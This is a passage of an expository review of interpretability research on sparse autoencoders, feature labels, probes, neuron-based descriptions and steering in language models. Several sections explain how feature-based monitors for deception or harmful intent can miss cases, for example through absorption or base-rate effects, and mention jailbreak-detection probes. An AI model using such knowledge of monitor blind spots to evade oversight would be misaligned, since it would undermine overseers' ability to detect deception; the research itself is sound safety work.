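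A label can correctly describe everything that activates a feature and still mislead, because the feature may be inactive on other text of the same kind. A feature's sensitivity is how reliably it activates on such text, which Templeton and colleagues had found difficult to measure. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, gave a language model fifteen passages that activated a feature, asked it for ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new passages activated the feature. They left the label out of the prompt so that a bad label could not affect the result. In a dictionary of a million features for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, 1,347 of the features they tested had labels scoring at least 0.9. Of these features, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new passages, including 23 that were active on a fifth or fewer.

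Flaws in the new passages did not explain why features failed to activate on them. In a blind comparison, people rated 79% of these passages as indistinguishable from the feature's real examples, compared with 83% of actual examples. One known cause of such failures is absorption, in which, for example, a general mathematics feature stays off when a narrower algebra feature is on. Wider dictionaries had lower sensitivity on average. The 82 features are only 6% of the well-labelled ones, but Tian and colleagues could test just 2,061 of the 10,000 features they had sampled. They had to exclude rare features and those that needed more context than a short extract provides, and abstract features may well be over-represented among these.

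### When the concept is rare

Even a sensitive feature that makes few errors can be wrong most of the times it is active. Suppose that one passage in 1,000 contains deception, and that a feature is active on 80% of those passages and on only 0.5% of the others. In a million passages, 1,000 contain deception and the feature is active on 800 of them. It is also active on 0.5% of the remaining 999,000, which comes to 4,995. The share of its activations that fall on deception is

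$$\frac{800}{800 + 4{,}995} \approx 14\%$$

In general, if a fraction $p$ of passages contain the concept, and the feature is active on a fraction $s$ of those and a fraction $f$ of the rest, the share is

$$P(\text{concept} \mid \text{active}) = \frac{s\,p}{s\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

For even half of the activations to be correct in this example, $f$ would have to fall from 0.5% to about 0.08%.

In an experiment with 500 deceptive passages and 500 others, the same feature would be active on 400 of the deceptive passages and two or three of the others, so more than 99% of its activations would be correct. The figure would be higher only because deception is more common in this test.

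The strongest examples can mislead in the same way. Suppose 400 of the 800 correct activations are strong, but only 10 of the 4,995 mistaken ones are. Then 98% of the strong activations are correct, and a list of the top twenty would probably contain no errors, even though six in seven of all activations are mistaken. A developer could set an alarm to respond only to strong activations, but it would then miss 60% of the deceptive passages.

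The grading in the Claude 3 Sonnet study samples the feature's own activations on ordinary text, so it avoids the distortion of a balanced test. It shows how well the label fits at each activation strength. An overall figure would also require knowing how many of the activations are weak.

### An examination with open models

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tried to reproduce the main findings about Claude 3 Sonnet and then looked for cases where those findings do not hold. Sonnet's internals are not open to outside researchers, so they used Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, with existing autoencoders for all 32 layers. Each autoencoder had about 32,000 features, with labels written by OpenAI's o4-mini. Their argument depends on the assumption that models trained in similar ways develop similar features.

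The tests confirmed the basic results. A feature in layer 18 labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms" was active on a passage about coffee in English, German and Japanese, although not on specialist words such as "ristretto". Its activation rose as sentences became more closely related to coffee. When the researchers amplified it, the model's completion of "My favorite drink is" changed from a margarita to coffee. Features for sadness and regret, for hypothetical statements and for lists also matched their labels, both in what activated them and in how they affected the output.

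Other labels were wrong, although the features themselves behaved quite regularly. A feature in layer 29 labelled "references to coffee" responded to the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". When the team suppressed it, the model completed a sentence about a funeral with words such as "casket". A "Morocco" feature responded to "mor" in "morsel" and "morals", and a feature labelled as exposure to hazards was just as active on the exposure of a photograph. "Coffee" is much more common than "coffin" in ordinary text, so a labelling model could easily be given many examples, none of which contradicted the label.

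Layer 18 had five features with coffee in their labels. For each one, Ronge and colleagues chose ten terms that fit its label, such as "Pinot Noir" for "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee". After rescaling, the matching feature was the most active on only two of the five lists. The drinks feature was not active on the word "coffee" alone, but was active after "cup of", even in "cup of poison". Across the network, three features had identical labels but behaved differently.

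Some features were active on almost every token. One labelled "climate change" was active on nearly 97% of tokens. Even if one token in a hundred came from a discussion of climate change, at most about 1% of the feature's activations could fall on those tokens. Other features were most active on the marker that opens every text, which their labels did not mention. Steering was also sometimes erratic. Slightly amplifying a tennis feature changed the model's stated favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and only a higher setting produced tennis.

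The examination shows that bad labels are easy to find, but not how common they are. Ronge and colleagues say they lacked the resources for a representative test, and they selected examples of failure much as earlier researchers had selected examples of success. Their dictionaries were also about a thousandth the size of the largest one for Sonnet, and a different model wrote the labels, so the error rate for Sonnet's labels could be higher or lower. They are still right in their main complaint that published accounts show the clearest features and leave readers to guess what proportion of the rest are as clear.

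### Testing an abstract label: reasoning

The "coff" feature's label was too abstract for what the feature responded to. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, looked for the same problem in features that other researchers associate with reasoning. They counted a feature as a reasoning feature only if it was more active on text that contains reasoning, stayed inactive on other text that merely uses words like "therefore", and remained active when the reasoning was reworded.

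In each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, researchers selected the 100 features that best separated reasoning from other text. They then took passages without reasoning and inserted a few of the words that most strongly activated each feature. This activated between 45% and 90% of the features, depending on the combination. For the remaining features, a language model wrote passages that contained no reasoning but still activated them. It also reworded real reasoning, keeping its meaning, until the features became less active. No feature passed all the tests.

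Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why an autoencoder might favour such cues. They describe an activation produced during reasoning as

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

where $v_1$ is the direction for a recurring cue, such as the word "wait", and $g$ is a random vector of typical length one, spread over $k-1$ other directions. It stands for everything that varies between one piece of reasoning and another. If the dictionary consists of exactly these $k$ perpendicular directions, a sparsity penalty of $\lambda$ shrinks every entry by $\lambda/2$ and sets any entry smaller than that to zero. Take $a = b = 1$, with 100 varying directions and $\lambda = 0.6$. The cue's entry of 1 becomes 0.7. The varying part has about the same total length, but its 100 entries are typically around 0.1, so nearly all of them disappear. The autoencoder keeps the cue and loses most of the reasoning.

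This is a simplified model, and a trained autoencoder might do better. The experiments also concern single features, so they don't show whether many features together track reasoning. But they do show that a large difference between two sets of text can establish little. The code-error feature in Sonnet passed a small version of this test when it stayed inactive on a misspelling in English. The features for inner conflict, sarcastic praise and deception still need to be tested on text that contains the typical words without the concept, and on text that contains the concept without the typical words.

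### Who chose the features

Templeton and colleagues say that they chose the four simple features because their meanings were straightforward, and that these features are not representative. They found the safety-related features by searching for them. One good example is enough to show that a certain kind of feature exists, but examples selected in this way cannot show how many features are equally clear or how many searches ended without a good result.

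Searching also makes it easier to find a feature that seems to fit. Many features are active on a single token, so a researcher with one prompt about deception can pick the one with the most suitable label. Using varied prompts makes a chance match unlikely, because each token activates only a small fraction of the dictionary. A more serious risk is that the prompts share something besides the intended concept. If every sarcastic prompt contains exaggerated praise, a feature for exaggerated praise will look like a feature for sarcasm.

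A fair test would define the population of features in advance, such as all the live features in one dictionary, then sample from it at random and report every result. It would use passages that activate the feature at all strengths, as well as closely similar passages that don't activate it. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) comes close to this design. For each autoencoder, it tests 100 randomly chosen active features and the 100 whose removal does the most damage. One language model writes the labels, and a different one tests them on articles not used in the labelling. The test passages include up to 50 active examples from across the range of strengths, 50 random inactive ones, and up to 50 harder cases in which the feature is inactive but another with a similar direction is active.

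Kim and colleagues report that manual checks also typically cover around a hundred features. If 70 out of 100 random features have accurate labels, the true proportion in the dictionary is probably between 61% and 79%, which is precise enough to judge the dictionary as a whole. But if one feature in 10,000 concerns deception, a random sample of 100 has only a 1% chance of including one, so it provides almost no evidence about whether deception labels are accurate. To assess those labels, researchers would have to collect every feature whose label mentions deception and test a random sample of them, without excluding the ones that look unpromising.

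### How far activation evidence reaches

The weakest of the five levels of claim is that a feature responds to a concept. The Claude 3 Sonnet study supports this for many features, and the work on Llama shows that some abstract labels also hold in another model. The next level is that a feature responds selectively to the concept. This has good support for a few features, such as those for code errors and addition, because the researchers varied the property while keeping the wording similar. For inner conflict, sarcasm, deception and power-seeking, the published examples make selectivity plausible but do not establish it.

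Even with good examples of what activates a feature, only an intervention can show that the feature influences behaviour. The steering demonstrations provide some evidence of influence, but do not show that the model's own computation uses the features. Activation strength is also a poor guide to whether it does. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude the sentence "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels" and removed active features one at a time. The two that mattered most for choosing "sad" over "happy" were a feature for wanting to be alone and one for sadness. Excluding features that responded to the start of the text, two of the three most active features responded to "be" in "want to be" and to the word "alone". Across this prompt and a similar experiment about the basketball player Kobe Bryant, the correlation between a feature's activation and the effect of removing it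 was only 0.12.

The gap is particularly important for features that seem to describe the model itself. When users asked Claude questions such as "How do you feel?", the most active features included ones for ghosts, for insincerely saying "I'm fine" and for AI escaping human control. The researchers warn against concluding that the model has feelings or malicious goals. A feature for emotion might be active because Claude is about to say that it has no emotions.

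## Whether features belong to the model or to the tool that finds them

A sparse autoencoder produces a dictionary from any activations it receives, and a labelling model can usually describe each entry. A feature labelled "deception" may therefore reflect how the language model works, or it may owe more to the training text, the autoencoder's objective or its random starting values. Researchers have run control experiments to separate these possibilities, and the results bear on two claims. The first is that the model's activations carry a concept in a form that later layers could use. The second is that a particular dictionary entry is one of the units the model computes with. The evidence is much stronger against the second claim, which can be false even if the first is true.

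### Untrained networks

In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) took Pythia models, which are open research models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced their trained weights with random numbers. They then trained autoencoders on the activations and used the standard automated methods to label and score the features. In many settings, the scores and reconstruction quality were similar for the random and trained networks.

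Even a random network gives each token the same starting vector every time, and its layers turn similar inputs into similar outputs. The activations on "coffee" therefore form a cluster, and an autoencoder can assign an entry to it. The label "mentions of coffee" will predict that entry's activations well, although the network has learned nothing about coffee.

The two sets of features did differ in abstraction. Features from random networks tended to respond to a single token, while those from trained networks were more often active across a range of tokens. A good automated score is therefore weak evidence that a feature belongs to the model when its label names a word. The result casts much less doubt on the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, which responds to both the bridge's Chinese name and photographs of it, because a random network has no way to connect the two.

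Agreement between separately trained models does distinguish trained networks from random ones. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) reports that individual coordinates of the residual stream respond to similar things in independently trained language models. The effect is close to zero at random initialisation. The similarity is surprising because the choice of axes for the stream is arbitrary. One possible explanation is that some coordinates receive most of their input from a few MLP neurons and take on those neurons' responses.

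### The same model with a different seed

If features were the model's own units, two autoencoders trained on the same model should find the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random starting values between training runs. In Llama 3 8B, about 30% of the features appeared in both runs. A researcher who finds a convincing sarcasm feature with one autoencoder may therefore find no counterpart with another.

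A later study by Gerasimov and colleagues (2026), *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, makes the result look less serious. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* summarises its finding as being that individual features often don't recur, but the subspaces they span mostly do. Just as different pairs of arrows can span the same sheet of paper, the features of two autoencoders can span the same plane of information while pointing in different directions within it. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the stable features carry most of the information that matters for reconstruction and prediction. The seed results are therefore evidence against treating each entry as a unit, but the model may still represent the concept somewhere in the shared subspace.

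In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan found that the most important features were, unexpectedly, less reproducible than others in seven of ten models. They ranked features by how much the model's loss rose when they removed each one, and counted a feature as shared if another run contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. In the five worst-affected models, which included GPT-2 and Qwen 2.5 7B, between 43.5 and 48 of the top 50 features had no match in another run, compared with only 19 to 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

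The cause is massive activations, which are enormous values that transformers produce in a few dimensions at a few token positions. They make the activations vary mostly along one direction, the first principal component (PC1), which accounts for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of these models. An autoencoder could represent PC1 with one feature, but nothing in the training of a TopK autoencoder favors that solution, because TopK limits the number of active features and not the size of their activations.

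Suppose PC1 is the horizontal axis and an activation is (100, 0). Two features with directions (0.5, 0.87) and (0.5, −0.87), each at strength 100, rebuild it exactly because their vertical parts cancel. Many other pairs would do equally well, so each run produces a different set. Removing the first feature leaves (50, −87), which has a large vertical component that the model never produced. In four models, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each top feature that lay outside PC1, and this alone caused 88–100% of the average damage. Most of the damage therefore came from breaking a cancellation that existed only in the dictionary, so it isn't evidence that the model depends on the feature, which is what ablation is meant to test.

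PC1 also distorts the standard measure of reconstruction. If it holds a share $w_1$ of the variance and the autoencoder rebuilds it almost perfectly, the unexplained share of everything else is

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{content}} \approx \frac{\text{FVU}_{\text{total}}}{1-w_1}$$

where FVU is the fraction of variance unexplained. For Qwen 2.5 7B the correction multiplies the error by about 890. A dictionary that explained 99.96% of the variance overall left 33% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained.

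When Delisle and Tan removed PC1 from the activations before training autoencoders, then added it back, the sharing rate for the top 50 features rose to 73–99.5% in the affected models. A penalty on the size of the activations had a similar effect. The autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet used such a penalty, so this fault may have affected them less. Neither remedy makes a whole dictionary reproducible. Even without PC1, only 44–68% of all features recurred.

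### Splitting and absorption

Changing the size of the dictionary also changes the features. Researchers call it feature splitting when one feature becomes several in a larger dictionary, as the San Francisco feature did in the Sonnet study. Splitting would be harmless if a larger dictionary only added detail. Absorption is a worse problem because it leaves a general feature inactive in some cases it should cover.

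*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) studied absorption using a property with a known answer, the first letter of a word. One feature in an autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B appeared to respond to words starting with S, but it was inactive on "short". A feature specific to "short" was active instead, and its direction included part of the direction for the initial S. A linear probe on the same activations still identified the letter, so the model had not lost the information.

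A small calculation shows why training favours this arrangement. Let $p$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $c$ the direction for the particular word "short", both of length one and at right angles. On other S-words the activation is $p$, and on "short" it is $p + c$. A dictionary with the entries $p$ and $c$ describes "short" with two active features, at a sparsity cost of $2\lambda$. Now replace $c$ with a single entry for $p + c$. It rebuilds "short" alone, and because its length is $\sqrt{2}$ the cost falls:

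$$\lambda\,\|p+c\| = \sqrt{2}\,\lambda \approx 1.41\,\lambda \;<\; 2\lambda$$

The S-feature must then stay off for "short". The encoder can do this by taking the dot product with $p - c$, which is 1 on other S-words and 0 on "short". Both dictionaries reconstruct perfectly, so they differ only in the penalty, which is lower for the one whose S-feature stays off for "short".

A dictionary can use fewer active features in the same way whenever one concept always implies another. Phishing is always deceptive, so if a dictionary has a phishing feature, training favors leaving the general deception feature off during phishing. Someone monitoring only the general feature would then miss a common form of deception, even though the model still represented phishing as deceptive.

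*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, by Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), asks whether some dictionary size avoids these problems. A canonical set of units would be unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no unit breaks down into smaller ones. To test completeness, the researchers moved features from larger dictionaries for GPT-2 into smaller ones. Some replaced features already there, but others improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionaries were incomplete.

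To test whether features are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first. A feature for Einstein broke down into parts for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The second autoencoder used 2,304 such parts, with about four active for each feature, and accounted for roughly 55% of the variance in a dictionary of 49,152 directions. Because small dictionaries were incomplete and large ones contained compounds, Leask and colleagues suggest choosing a size to suit the question. That is sensible advice for a measuring instrument, but following it means giving up the idea that any one dictionary lists the model's concepts.

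The angles between features depend partly on the tool as well. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, define the effective interference between features $i$ and $j$ as

$$I_{ij} = \rho_{ij}\,\pi_{ij}\,M_{ij}$$

where $\rho_{ij}$ is the dot product of their directions, $\pi_{ij}$ is how often both are active, and $M_{ij}$ is the average product of their strengths when they are. Two features with similar directions do not interfere at all if they never occur together.

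In the example of three arrows in a plane, features 1 and 2 were both active at strength 1, but each reading came out as ½. An autoencoder that must read and write along the same directions and has no offsets can correct those readings only by turning the two arrows towards a right angle. An autoencoder with offsets can raise the readings without moving the arrows. Costa and Tolooshams confirmed on Pythia-160M that different designs produce consistently different patterns of overlap. The neighbourhoods around a feature such as "inner conflict" in Sonnet may therefore depend on the autoencoder's design as well as on the model.

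### Comparisons with simple probes

A dictionary could be one description among many and still be useful. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared probes trained on autoencoder features with ordinary methods, such as logistic regression on the raw activations, across 113 classification datasets. The tests used limited examples, unbalanced classes, some corrupted labels, or test text of a different kind from the training data, all conditions in which a dictionary of meaningful features ought to help. The autoencoder probes sometimes helped on individual datasets. But adding them to a set of ordinary methods, and choosing the best on validation data, gave no consistent improvement over the ordinary methods alone.

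An interpretability team at Google DeepMind got a similar result on a safety task, which was one reason it later gave autoencoders lower priority. *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025) tested ways to detect harmful intent in users' requests. The test requests included jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) of kinds that were not in the training data. A linear probe on the raw activations was nearly perfect even on these unfamiliar prompts. No single autoencoder feature did well, and a combination of about twenty fitted the training examples but generalised worse than the probe. Autoencoders trained on chat data closed about half of the gap.

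These comparisons do not show which directions the model uses. A probe is trained on labelled examples of one concept and can combine any cues that predict it, whereas an autoencoder has to represent everything in the activations without such labels. A researcher must therefore think of a concept, such as harmful intent, before training a probe for it, but an autoencoder can reveal concepts that nobody thought to look for. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) defend autoencoders on this ground in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*.

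That defence does not cover information missing from the dictionary. The DeepMind team also trained probes on the autoencoders' reconstructions, and these performed worse than probes on the original activations, which suggests that the reconstructions had lost something relevant. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing one layer's activations with reconstructions from the best autoencoders of the time usually left a model predicting text about as well as one trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the computing power. Leo Gao, who has worked on autoencoders at OpenAI, broadly agreed, but proposed also judging autoencoders by how well people can explain when each feature is active. Neel Nanda, a member of the DeepMind team, thought that it was hard to convert the loss in performance reliably into computing power, and that the field did not know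 how to measure an autoencoder's quality.

### What a probe can learn by itself

Probes also have a weakness, which is that they can learn categories the model never learned. Hewitt and Liang (2019) showed this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They first trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag, such as 12 for "table" and 31 for "run". The model could not have learned these tags, because the experimenters had invented them. A probe could score well only by recognising each word from its activation and memorising the tag.

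A linear probe and a small neural network both reached about 97% accuracy on the real task. On the control task, the linear probe reached 71% and the network 93%. Hewitt and Liang call the difference in accuracy between the two tasks selectivity. The linear probe's selectivity was 26 points and the network's was between 4 and 5. The network's success on parts of speech is therefore weak evidence of how ELMo organises grammar, because the network could have memorised most of the answers from the identities of the words.

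Control tasks weaken a common kind of evidence that a model represents a concept at all, but they don't refute the claim that it does. A probe can decode parts of speech by memorisation even from a model that represents them, and an intervention is the way to find out whether the model does. Autoencoders are less exposed to this objection because they are trained without the labels, but a researcher who searches millions of dictionary entries for one that matches a set of labels brings back part of the problem.

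*Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) applies a related control to directions for mathematical concepts, comparing them with pseudo-concepts that are each built from 90 randomly chosen texts. A real concept's direction drifts from layer to layer, with a cosine similarity of 0.88–0.90 between neighbouring layers. The pseudo-concepts give the same numbers, so the drift is a property of the residual stream, not evidence that the model gradually transforms the concept. The pattern of similarities among all the concepts is far more stable, with a correlation of 0.98–0.99 between two layers, though using the same texts at every layer may inflate that figure. How a concept relates to others may be better evidence about the model than its direction at any one layer.

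### Concepts that are not single directions

Every method so far looks for single directions, but the circles of weekdays and months lie in a plane. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found such circles by grouping autoencoder features with similar directions. They then changed the position on the circle while Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B completed sentences such as "Two days from Monday is". The answers changed to the corresponding days, which is evidence that the models use the circle in their calculations.

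A dictionary can reconstruct such a circle exactly even if its labels don't show that the circle exists. If the seven days lie at equal angles on a circle of radius one, the dictionary with the lowest sparsity penalty has one entry for each day, with one active at a time and a penalty of $\lambda$. Its labels would be "Monday", "Tuesday" and so on. Only the angles between the entries' directions would show that the days form a cycle, with a cosine of 0.62 for neighbouring days and −0.90 for days three apart. Another dictionary, with four entries for left, right, up and down, would also reconstruct every day exactly, but usually with two entries active and a higher penalty, and none of its entries would have a sensible name.

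Quantities that vary continuously are harder still. If a concept can take any position on the circle and only one entry may be active, the worst squared error with $N$ evenly spaced entries is $\sin^2(\pi/N)$. Keeping it below 1% takes 32 entries for a single variable. The number multiplies when the concept varies in two or three ways at once and fills a curved surface or solid (a manifold). *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee et al., 2025) shows that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the number of characters it has written on a line as a position on a curve in a space of a few dimensions. Separate dictionary features cover different stretches of this curve. Each feature responds to something real, but the model computes with the curve as a whole.

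Inner conflict or sarcasm could have a similar structure, with degrees and varieties that blend into one another, and a dictionary would split each into many narrower features. Dictionaries also have difficulty with concepts at different levels of generality. Later layers might use the whole Einstein direction when recalling dates, but only its "scientist" part when choosing a pronoun or a tone. Both directions would then affect the model's output, but a dictionary that adds up its active entries cannot use both at full strength, because it would count the scientist part twice. These difficulties suggest that a list of directions is the wrong way to represent some concepts, not that models lack them.

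### The return to neurons

In October 2026 Cammarata, a researcher at the AI interpretability company Goodfire, argued that the field had never needed the dictionaries. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* revisits the evidence that neurons mix unrelated concepts. Much of it came from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network in which one well-known neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata worked on the original studies and now thinks their interpretation was wrong. According to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), the neuron responded to a V shape common to both.

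Cammarata now says that no later neuron in InceptionV1 reads the combination of several dog neurons that had seemed to carry a car feature in the network's best-known circuit. Nearly all the neurons in the last layer had looked uninterpretable, which Cammarata attributes to the architecture. After retraining the network with ordinary improvements, at the same size and on the same data, Cammarata found 99–100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. Smaller versions had coarser neurons, such as one for all cars where a larger network had several for different kinds, but they did not pack unrelated things together.

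Cammarata proposes that most apparent mixtures in language models result from "recursive generalization", in which a neuron extends its role step by step during training. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". In most recent models, a neuron's activation can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive, and Cammarata counts each end as a separate pole. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Cammarata warns that these figures depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations the count includes.

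That is a large change from 2023, when the same researcher's project at OpenAI rated about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Better tools and a looser standard for what counts as a single concept partly explain the change. A neuron that responds to the *Titanic*, and more weakly to steam engines, meets that standard if one accepts the connection between them. The online post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* warns against treating superposition and polysemantic neurons as the same thing. A different reading of InceptionV1 does not undermine Elhage and colleagues' demonstration of superposition in small networks.

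The companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), has firmer numbers. (Tigges also worked on the study of canonical units.) It examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many small MLPs called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero on every token raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role in the model's circuits, or one role with by far the largest effect. AI agents experimented on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given a description, a judge model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Simulating a neuron's strong activations from its description reversed 73% of the restorable damage caused by removing the neuron.

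Random text is an easy comparison because it seldom contains near misses, like "coffin" for a coffee neuron. Also, if a neuron is strongly active in only one passage in 1,000, and the 5% error rate applies equally to passages with and without strong activity, only about 2% of the judge's positive answers would be correct. The recovery figure is better evidence because it tests whether the description captures what the rest of the model depends on from the neuron.

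In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, which came from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what neurons write to the residual stream instead of what activates them. Each neuron adds one fixed vector, multiplied by its activation. They interpreted these vectors with the Jacobian lens, a method that lists the words an activation makes a model more likely to say. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active both for a question about a password-cracking tool and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it pushes the model towards "John", because the tool is called John the Ripper and the Gospel is attributed to John. Judged by its inputs alone, the neuron is clearly polysemantic, and an automated description of its activations did not mention the name.

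In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. Moving a neuron's output to most other layers also left its meaning roughly the same. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally stood for related concepts, so the fact was spread out and still readable. The 1% figure concerns outputs that the lens can turn into words, so it does not mean that 99% of neurons respond to only one thing. A neuron whose effect has no obvious vocabulary, as might be true of reluctance or irony, would be harder to judge.

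### Replies to the case for neurons

Goodfire's sparsity figure came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), by the pseudonymous researchers inneratom-ai, measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token if their loss is allowed to rise by 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rises from about 14,000 to 286,000. Goodfire's model looks less sparse when the count includes the shared expert, which processes every token and which the original test left untouched. The model then keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule.

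This is the best argument for retaining dictionaries. The 286,000 neurons average about 4,600 for each of the 62 layers in the largest Gemma 3 model, whereas fewer than 300 features were active on an average token in the Sonnet dictionaries. The comparison is rough, because the models differ and the Sonnet features left up to 35% of the variance unexplained. The gap may also disappear when neurons and features describe the same part of a model. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as autoencoder features, and use neurons to trace circuits.

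Older evidence favours combinations of neurons over single neurons. The earlier comparison on Claude 3 Sonnet found random features easier to describe than random neurons, though it judged neurons by what activated them, a practice Shone and Dunlap criticise. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that principal components explained AlexNet, another image-recognition network, more completely and more clearly than neurons did. Neuron labels also need the same controls as feature labels. For models of computer code, *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) proposes comparing a neuron's response to a construct in its proper role with its response to the same token outside that role, and measuring its ordinary behaviour on a third set of code. For example, a neuron for loops should respond to "for" when it starts a loop but not when it appears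 in a comment.

The same news report says that Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Nanda found it interesting but did not think it changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that interpretability was originally meant partly to anticipate problems that nobody had yet observed. A description that works on ordinary text may not be enough to anticipate such problems.

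Both sides could be right about different parts of the model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects features to overlap in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons, partly because the stream needs more compression and partly because overlap everywhere would create too much interference. The Sonnet features came from the residual stream, so the argument against overlap in neurons does not directly apply to them. If Linsefors is right, a researcher could read what each MLP neuron adds to the stream and still need another method to work out what the stream contains after dozens of layers have added to it.

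Neither side denies that language models represent concepts. Goodfire assumes this when it describes neurons, and the seed, splitting and absorption results are compatible with it. Those results are evidence against the belief that a dictionary entry is a natural unit, and against relying on a single entry to detect a concept. The results from random networks and control tasks raise a broader doubt, because they show that a label can score well, or a probe can be accurate, even when the model has not learned the corresponding concept.

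Using neurons instead of autoencoder features does not close the gap with trained classifiers either. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap selected neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons beat keyword search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, much as autoencoder features had at DeepMind. The same kind of neuron worked about as well as trained methods when used as a steering vector.

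## Evidence from changing features

A direction can detect a concept poorly and still steer the model well, as Shone and Dunlap's neurons did, so researchers also have to test what happens when they change it. If a direction represents a concept, increasing its value, removing it or copying in its value from another text should change the model's behaviour in ways that fit the concept, without changing unrelated answers.

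### Adding, removing and swapping

Steering usually means adding a multiple of a direction to the residual stream:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where $h$ is the activation, $v$ is a direction of length one, and $\alpha$ is the strength. A negative $\alpha$ pushes the activation the opposite way. Templeton and colleagues instead fixed an autoencoder feature at a chosen value $c$ and left everything else in the activation alone, including the part that the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct. This is steering with a strength that depends on how active the feature already was:

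$$h' = h + \big(c - f_i(h)\big)\, w_i^{\text{dec}}$$

Ablation removes whatever the activation contains along $v$, and a swap replaces it with the value from another text, the source, whose activation is $h_s$:

$$h' = h - (v \cdot h)\,v \qquad\qquad h' = h + \big(v \cdot (h_s - h)\big)\,v$$

If $v = (1, 0)$, $h = (3, 4)$ and $h_s = (-2, 7)$, steering with a strength of 2 gives (5, 4), ablation gives (0, 4), and the swap gives (−2, 4). The swap is the least artificial of the three in one respect, because it inserts a value that the model produced. Copying the whole activation from the source is a standard method called activation patching. Researchers have also swapped concepts using the Jacobian lens.

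### Emotion directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), by Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, applies steering to a large set of abstract concepts. The researchers started from a list of 171 emotion words and built a direction for each, without using a sparse autoencoder.

Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, describes the procedure and repeats it on Gemma 2 27B. Claude wrote 12 stories for every combination of an emotion and one of 100 topics, 205,200 stories in all. For each story, the researchers averaged the activations from the fiftieth token onwards, at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. If $\mu_e$ is the average over all stories about emotion $e$, the direction is

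$$d_e = \mu_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{e'} \mu_{e'}$$

Every emotion has the same 100 topics, so the topics cancel out. The researchers then ran the model on emotionally neutral dialogues and found the directions along which its activations varied most. From each $d_e$, they removed the components along enough of these directions to account for half of the variance.

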